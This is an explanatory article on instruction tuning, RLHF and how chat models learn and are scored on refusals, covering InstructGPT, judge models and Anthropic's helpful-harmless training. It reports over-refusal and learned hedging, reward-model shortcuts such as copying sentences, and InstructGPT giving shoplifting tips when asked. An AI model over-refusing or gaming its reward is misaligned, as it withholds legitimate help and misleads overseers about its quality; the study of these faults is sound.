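# Instruction tuning from human feedback and the refusals of chat models

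## What are instruction tuning, human feedback and refusal?

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. Developers then train it for a much shorter time on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The resulting chat model answers questions and carries out requests, but refuses some. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that later chat models followed, this further training took less than 2% of the computing and data that the first stage did, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Researchers still disagree about how much such a short stage can change a model, and in particular how firmly it can instil refusals.

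### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. (GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257.) A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

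$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

where $x_k$ is the token at position $k$ and the bar means "given". The loop handles the user's words and the model's own output alike. Once a token is in the text, every later token has to fit it, so an answer that happens to open with "I cannot" will probably go on as a refusal.

A model with only this first stage of training is a base model, and it may well continue a question instead of answering it. On web pages, one question often follows another, as in a quiz or an exam paper. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, what a list was for in a short piece of code. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time, it produced three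 more story assignments. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT wrote a plain sentence about people going to the Moon and taking pictures.

A base model can answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues picked their prompts to show GPT-3 failing to do so, and it still answered the code question about half the time. But nothing makes an answer more likely than some other plausible continuation, unless the prompt is long enough to do so. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message, and this was enough to make Anthropic's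 models behave like a helpful assistant. None of the conversations contained a refusal, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. So a model learns at least some of what it needs for refusal from ordinary text.

Fine-tuning makes such a change permanent. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) shift. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, each example is a prompt $x$ with a model answer $y$ that a person or another model has written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the quantity that this training lowers, for one example, as

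$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the example answer so far, and training raises the probability of the example's next token.

### Learning from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses in SFT. The formula doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so an invented fact and a clumsy synonym both count only as departures from the example. It also pulls the model towards bad examples as well as good ones. Comparisons between answers provide information that examples lack, and the technique for using them came from work on simulated robots and video games.

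Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviours that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. From the choices they fitted a reward model, which gives each clip a score $r$ such that

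$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Equal scores predict that the judge is equally likely to pick either clip, and a lead of 1 predicts that the judge picks the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the agent to earn higher scores. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though the Atari results were more mixed. The team asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores.

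They also ran into the method's typical failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but didn't try to score any, which produced endless rallies. A reward model only approximates the judgement of the people who trained it, and it can be badly wrong about behaviour they never saw.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the technique over to text, using GPT-2. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough: people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000, and the tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some labellers used it as a quick check for accuracy, which would mean that the model had learned the labellers' shortcut. To limit this kind of drift, training subtracted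 a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers that $\pi$ produces, the logarithm is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". At the start of an answer the base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and after training they stand at 0.1 and 0.9. For each token, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old, weight it by the new probability, and add up:

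$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx -0.208 + 1.354 = 1.146$$

If training had moved the probabilities only to 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence would be about 0.007, and with no change it would be zero. The divergence also depends on the order in which the models are compared, and measuring the first case from the base model's side gives 1.363. In a real model the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and researchers can calculate it separately at each position in an answer. Qi and colleagues did this and found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

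Stiennon and colleagues repeated the summarisation work with larger models, 64,832 comparisons and much closer contact with the labellers. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with SFT. Some of the gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the target of this training is imprecise even with careful supervision. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

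An assistant that takes any request needs a broader standard than a model that writes summaries, whose purpose is fairly clear. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of confidence, including about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, ideally even when the user disguises the purpose. Askell and colleagues noted that these criteria conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful, and that what counts as harm varies with the culture, the user and the setting.

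### Refusal and how researchers score it

A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the prompt asks. Suppose someone types, "Write a note from my doctor saying I was ill on Monday." A base model might continue the line as if it were the start of a forum post, adding a complaint about a suspicious boss. An instruction-following model writes the note. A model with refusal training declines to write in a doctor's name, and perhaps offers to draft an honest message to the employer. Whether it should decline depends on facts outside the prompt. If the note is a prop for a school play, declining is an over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. A jailbreak is an input that causes the opposite failure, in which a model complies with a request it was trained to refuse.

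Many answers fall between compliance and refusal. In *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-refusal, annotators sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes compliance and refusal. An answer that only suggested decorating a piñata instead of smashing it counted as a full refusal, even if its tone was friendly. The annotators sorted the answers by hand because refusals take many forms, which differ between models. They agreed with each other on 93.8% to 98.4% of answers, depending on the model.

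Larger studies use a judge model, a second language model that receives the request, the answer and a written definition of harm, and judges whether the answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues put 330 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers judged harmful, so 33 harmful answers would make a rate of 10%. When someone is trying to defeat the refusals, the same share is called the attack success rate. Neither rate is simply 100% minus the refusal rate, because some answers are gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

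Judge models can agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.91 on refusal and 0.86 on unsafe compliance, though this comes from one annotator and a small sample. Raw percentages can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In the same paper, two judge models from different companies gave the same verdict on unsafe compliance for 95.2% of 250 answers, but kappa was only 0.67. Unsafe answers were rare, so a judge that called every answer safe would still have agreed with either model more than 90% of the time.

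*Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures a judge's errors with two rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge passes as safe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe answers that it flags. In the human check in *SARSteer* (2025), the judge's errors were mostly false positives. It missed 3 of the 186 answers that people called unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 that people called safe. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless text on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger. A judge that makes this error overstates the harmfulness rate of a model that explains its refusals.

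Other judges make different mistakes on mixed answers. While working on *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers found that their refusal judge was counting partial refusals as refusals, along with refusals followed by general information about the harmful topic, so they rewrote its instructions. In tests for *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), judge models recognised refusals well but overrated the harm in answers that promised harmful content without giving it, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. So when a jailbreak works by getting a model to start by agreeing, some of its apparent successes may contain only the agreement.

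How well judges detect harm also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Changing the written definition of harm may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition differed from what they already treated as unsafe.

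However, rewording the judge's instructions can change the results a lot even when the definition stays fixed. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and had it score the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels and so could not say which version was right. Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where it is debatable whether a paraphrase does harm. The rate varied by at most 5.4 percentage points in every other category. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

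The choice of judge seems to matter less when answers are more clear-cut. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), four judges rated how often a defended model complied with harmful requests. Their rates ranged from 1.96% to 2.82%, although they disagreed on many individual answers. A drop in compliance from most requests to almost none would probably still appear with a different judge, but a gap of a few points between two papers that used different judges might disappear if both used the same one.

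## How did the original method work, and what did it establish?

Stiennon and colleagues had trained a model to do one narrow task from human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce higher-scoring answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these three steps as the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared, and says developers now use more stages and more data. RLHF is still the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), though other models may now write the example answers.

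### The prompts and the people who judged the answers

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. A notice there told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Contractors wrote the first prompts as well as the answers, because people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. In January 2021, OpenAI added a model trained on the contractors' examples to the Playground, and the instructions customers typed to it supplied most of the later data.

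Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from the training prompts. They also split the training and test prompts by customer, so a model couldn't do well on the tests by memorising one customer's habits. Contractors sorted the prompts by purpose and found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% asked an open question and 11.2% asked for ideas. About 96% were in English.

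About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote the example answers and ranked the models' answers. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to a few delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and a score of 6 out of 7 on the replies. The labellers who passed agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed.

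The models therefore learned what a particular group of people wanted. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this and claimed only that the method can fit a model to a specific group's preferences.

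### From example answers to a reward model

The first step used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the training prompts and customers wrote 1,430. The prompts were less varied than the total suggests, because the team often made several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample questions and answers shown with it. Half of the example answers to contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

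The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The model was already overfitting after one epoch, meaning that it fit the training examples at the expense of predicting new ones, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more training. Reproducing a labeller's exact words is evidently a different goal from writing an answer that labellers like. Stiennon and colleagues had made this one of their complaints about SFT.

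For the second step, a labeller ranked between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking collects preference pairs efficiently, because $K$ answers contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for every possible next token, it produces a single number for a prompt and a complete answer. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the prompts:

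$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller ranked higher (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one ranked lower. The reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The fraction in front of the sum turns it into an average over all the pairs in one ranking. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference, by the same rule that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips.

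Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C and D, best first, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A scores 1 more than B, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the pair contributes $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. The other two pairs with a gap of 1 contribute the same amount. The two pairs with a gap of 2 contribute 0.13 each, and the pair with a gap of 3 contributes 0.05. The average over the six pairs is 0.21. If the labeller had ranked B above A, only that pair's contribution would have changed, to 1.31, and the average would have been 0.37. Training would then have pushed B's score up and A's down.

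Only the gaps between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Before the third step, the team shifted the scale so that the labellers' own example answers scored 0 on average.

When the team shuffled all the pairs of answers together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update fixed this and took less computation, since the model had to process each answer only once. A reward model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) was also sometimes unstable in training, so the team used one with 6 billion to score models of every size, including the largest InstructGPT, which was about thirty times as big.

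To check whether reward models learned more than the tastes of particular labellers, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained the models on choices from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often, so a much higher figure was hardly possible. But all the labellers had passed the same screening, so the small drop doesn't show that the scores would reflect the preferences of a different population.

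### Reinforcement learning with two restraints

The third step needs no new human judgements. The model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the model's weights. Another 6-billion-parameter model, which starts as a copy of the reward model, predicts each score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the score is above the prediction and less likely if it is below. PPO also limits each adjustment. With the team's settings, once a token's probability has moved 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer, further change brings no benefit in training. Training used 31,144 customer prompts and 256,000 answers, or about eight answers per prompt.

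The complete objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, with weights $\phi$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from, which stays fixed. The first average is over customers' prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model in training writes for them. The brackets contain the reward model's score minus the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had used. Here the penalty compares the model in training with the supervised model, and $\beta$ is 0.02.

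In the toy model of the previous section, training raised the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.9. If 0.2 had been the supervised model's probability, an answer consisting of that one token would incur a penalty of $0.02 \times \ln(0.9/0.2) \approx 0.03$. Longer answers can cost more, because the logarithms add up over the tokens. If an answer has 50 tokens and training has made each of them twice as likely, the penalty is

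$$0.02 \times 50 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A lead of 0.69 in the reward model's score would cancel this penalty. A lead of that size means the reward model predicts that labellers would choose the new answer over the old one two times in three, so this much drift is worthwhile only if the predicted rate is at least that high. An answer that has become less likely earns a small bonus instead, but the penalty averaged over the model's own answers is never negative.

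People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a penalty of $\beta = 2$. The best values of $\beta$ were around 0.01 and 0.02.

The last part of the objective averages over passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text, rather than over answers, and rewards the model for still predicting them well. The coefficient $\gamma$, set at 27.8, controls its weight. Ouyang and colleagues called models trained without this part "PPO" and models trained with it "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT refers to PPO-ptx. OpenAI noted in its January 2022 announcement that the models customers used came from the same human data but a somewhat different training method.

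### How much people preferred the results

In the main test, labellers compared answers from different models to prompts from the test customers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

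GPT-3 is a weak baseline without help from the prompt, so the researchers also tested it with an introduction containing examples of instructions followed properly. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best wording, and they used the reward model to choose between the results. Against GPT-3 with this introduction, InstructGPT won 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, so a good prompt closed some of the gap but less than half of it. The results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, apart from a slight drop for the larger InstructGPT models. The researchers needed this check because customers had written the main test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it.

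The supervised models ranked between prompted GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning on example answers accounted for part of the improvement and learning from comparisons added more. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the supervised 175-billion-parameter model.

Labellers who had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. This is stronger evidence that the improvement went beyond one team's taste than the reward-model check was. But both groups came from the same two hiring companies and worked on the same kinds of prompt.

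Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether any large set of instructions would have done as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of standard academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models did worse than the one trained on only 13,000 examples from labellers, probably because the academic collections consist largely of question answering and classification, tasks with answers that a program can check. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

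Labellers also recorded specific faults. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less" more reliably than GPT-3, and was less likely to attempt the wrong task altogether.

The evidence on truthfulness outside such tasks is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tend to draw common misconceptions from people and models. An automatic scorer rated 25.1% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 68.9% for the largest InstructGPT. But Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who helped build the test, pointed out that the scorer overstated the gains. When people rated the answers, the improvement was small, though statistically significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did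 slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT could still give very bad answers. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and when asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it began by explaining that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to labellers had partly caused this hedging. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model could have learned to reward hedging everywhere.

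### The price in other abilities and in computing

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some things that GPT-3 had done well. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax: the price, in other abilities, of making a model behave as people want. It matters for safety because developers may avoid a training method that makes their models less capable. These are their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, without examples in the prompt:

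| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: answer from a passage, or recognise that it has no answer (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reason about the facts and numbers in a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

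F1 and BLEU both measure how far the model's output overlaps with a reference answer, and higher is better. PPO alone lowered the score by about 20 points on SQuADv2 and 15 on translation. Training on the original text at the same time, which the $\gamma$ term adds, recovered most of both losses. On HellaSwag it raised the model's score above GPT-3's. It recovered little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score by more than 11 points. When the prompt included examples of the task, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and came close on DROP (33.3 against 35.3), which suggests that the model still had some of the ability it seemed to have lost, but that it was harder to bring out.

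Strengthening the KL penalty, which also holds the model near its starting point, did not remove the losses on DROP and SQuADv2. The team tested this with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original GPT model as the fixed one and raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward model's scores also fell sharply. The penalty applies only to answers that the model gives to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts never exercise. Passages from the original training text exercise a wide range of those abilities.

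The remedy has drawbacks. The team used eight passages of original text for every answer, which doubled the training time. When they trained the small model on twice as many answers, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell below GPT-3's again. They also warned that the original text could reinforce bad behaviour it contains, and suggested filtering it. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which preference pairs to train on, so that a model gains as much and forgets as little as possible.

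The method took little computing compared with GPT-3's original training, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. The largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.1% of the original, and the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training would bring more benefit than building larger models.

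Because the stage is so short, OpenAI suggested that it unlocks abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. InstructGPT's handling of other languages fits this view. Almost none of the fine-tuning data was in Swedish, yet when the researchers asked for the time-travelling frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote one, mostly in English, in which the frog is sometimes "the groda". The model had apparently learned something general about carrying out requests and applied it, imperfectly, to a language it knew from its original training. The evidence is thin, since the team chose such prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often the model followed requests in other languages.

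### What InstructGPT did with harmful requests

The same habit of carrying out requests extended to harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues asked both models how to steal from a grocery shop without being caught. GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including one about getting out of paying for a car, which was harmless only because it didn't answer the question. InstructGPT wrote that no method was guaranteed and then gave a paragraph of tips. A model that reliably does what people ask needs something to stop it when a request is harmful, and InstructGPT's training provided very little.

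This happened because the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of both truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful, so in those cases the method would train a model away from refusal. For example, labellers following the instruction would generally rank a refusal to help with shoplifting below an answer that gave advice. The reward model would learn to score the refusal lower, and PPO would then make it less likely. The labellers did take harm into account, and OpenAI had selected them partly for their sensitivity to it.

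For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order, telling labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness in most tasks. Labellers could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. InstructGPT's 85% win rate was therefore measured under stricter standards than those used in its training.

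Harmful requests were too rare in the test for the change to matter much, so the result is weak evidence that the model was safe. Labellers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts and 0.9% of the supervised training prompts as containing sensitive content, a category that also covers many legitimate requests. When they checked answers for sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups, or encouragement of abuse, they found too few cases to separate the models, and OpenAI reported equally low rates for InstructGPT and GPT-3. A model could therefore win nearly every comparison and still help almost anyone who asked it for something dangerous.

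The researchers at first asked labellers whether each output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because the answer depended too much on speculation about how someone would use the text. An abusive paragraph would do damage in a customer-service chat, for example, but could help train an abuse detector. The narrower checks that replaced the question were easier to apply but covered less of what people mean by harm.

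A test of toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful text, shows the effect of obedience more clearly. The team gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher is more toxic, were:

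| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction about tone, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It became less toxic when the researchers asked for respectful text, and much more toxic than GPT-3 when they asked for offensive text. Under the offensive instruction, the 6-billion-parameter version had a toxicity score of 0.512, against 0.261 for GPT-3 of the same size. Human raters found the same pattern with no instruction and with the respectful one. InstructGPT's reduction in toxic output, which Ouyang and colleagues put at about 25%, therefore holds only when users request respectful text. The training made the model more responsive to instructions about tone, so a hostile user could get toxic text from it as easily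 as a polite user could get respectful text.

The supervised model looks better in the table because its toxicity scores are low under all three instructions, but human raters liked its continuations least and found that they followed poorly from the opening. The researchers suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, and a model can get a good toxicity score by writing almost nothing.

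Bias did not improve either. The team used two sets of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as a name or pronoun, so that a mechanic finishes "his" repair in one and "her" repair in the other. They measured how evenly a model divides its probability between the two sentences using entropy, which is 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as the model favours one sentence. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. On the pronoun test, called Winogender, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. On the broader CrowS-Pairs test, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.696 and 0.243, while GPT-3 scored 0.796 and 0.362, so InstructGPT was more biased by this measure. However, entropy shows only how strongly a model prefers one sentence, not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear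 pattern in the direction of the preferences.

The InstructGPT paper says that perhaps the greatest limitation of its models is that they usually follow an instruction "even if that could lead to harm in the real world". The researchers allowed the models to produce harmful or dishonest text when a user asked for it. They planned to explore refusal in later work, so the paper did not introduce the refusal training that readers may associate with ChatGPT.

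They argued that the same techniques could teach a model to decline requests if the data favoured declining. Labellers could search for a model's worst behaviour, label it, and add it to the training set. They expected two difficulties. Applications carry different risks, so developers would probably want to adjust a model's refusals after training. A model might also generalise too far and refuse innocent requests, a fault now called over-refusal.

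When OpenAI released the models, it also acknowledged that following instructions better could make them easier to misuse, and that getting them to refuse reliably was "an important open research problem". In the meantime, the company relied on measures outside the model. It reviewed customers' applications before launch, filtered content and monitored use.

In November 2022, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with InstructGPT's method on slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples. The company had now "made efforts to make the model refuse inappropriate requests", but it acknowledged that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions anyway. It added a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. It also found that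 training the model to be more cautious about facts made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

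## How was refusal added to preference training?

Preference training can teach a model to comply with a harmful request or to refuse it, depending on which answer the labellers prefer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One possible answer is to recommend a fictional app. Another is to advise against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.

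Suppose a reward model scores both answers 0. It then predicts that a labeller is equally likely to choose either, so the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ whichever one the labeller picks. Labellers who put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did, will tend to pick the app, so training will raise its score and lower the refusal's. If labellers are told to pick the less harmful answer, they will choose the refusal, and training will change the scores by the same amount in the opposite directions. Once the gap reaches 2, the reward model gives the labellers' choice a probability of 88%, and reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to answer that way.

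So developers could add refusal without a new algorithm, using harmful requests and judgements that favoured declining them. It was harder to keep those judgements from worsening the answers to ordinary requests, and most of the methods below are meant to solve this problem.

### Anthropic's separate judgements of help and harm

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described an assistant that Anthropic had trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that involved text and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get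 the model to use abusive language or help with something like a bank robbery, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful answer. The other answer was then treated as the better one in training.

The first round of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of close checking. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 73%.

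To measure how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the team trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on the other kind, which means they tended to prefer the wrong answer. This is probably because a model trained only on helpfulness data favours complete, cooperative answers, which are often the harmful ones in red-teaming conversations.

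Mixing the data largely solved this problem for the reward models, especially the large ones. When the team raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that large models are better at classifying requests.

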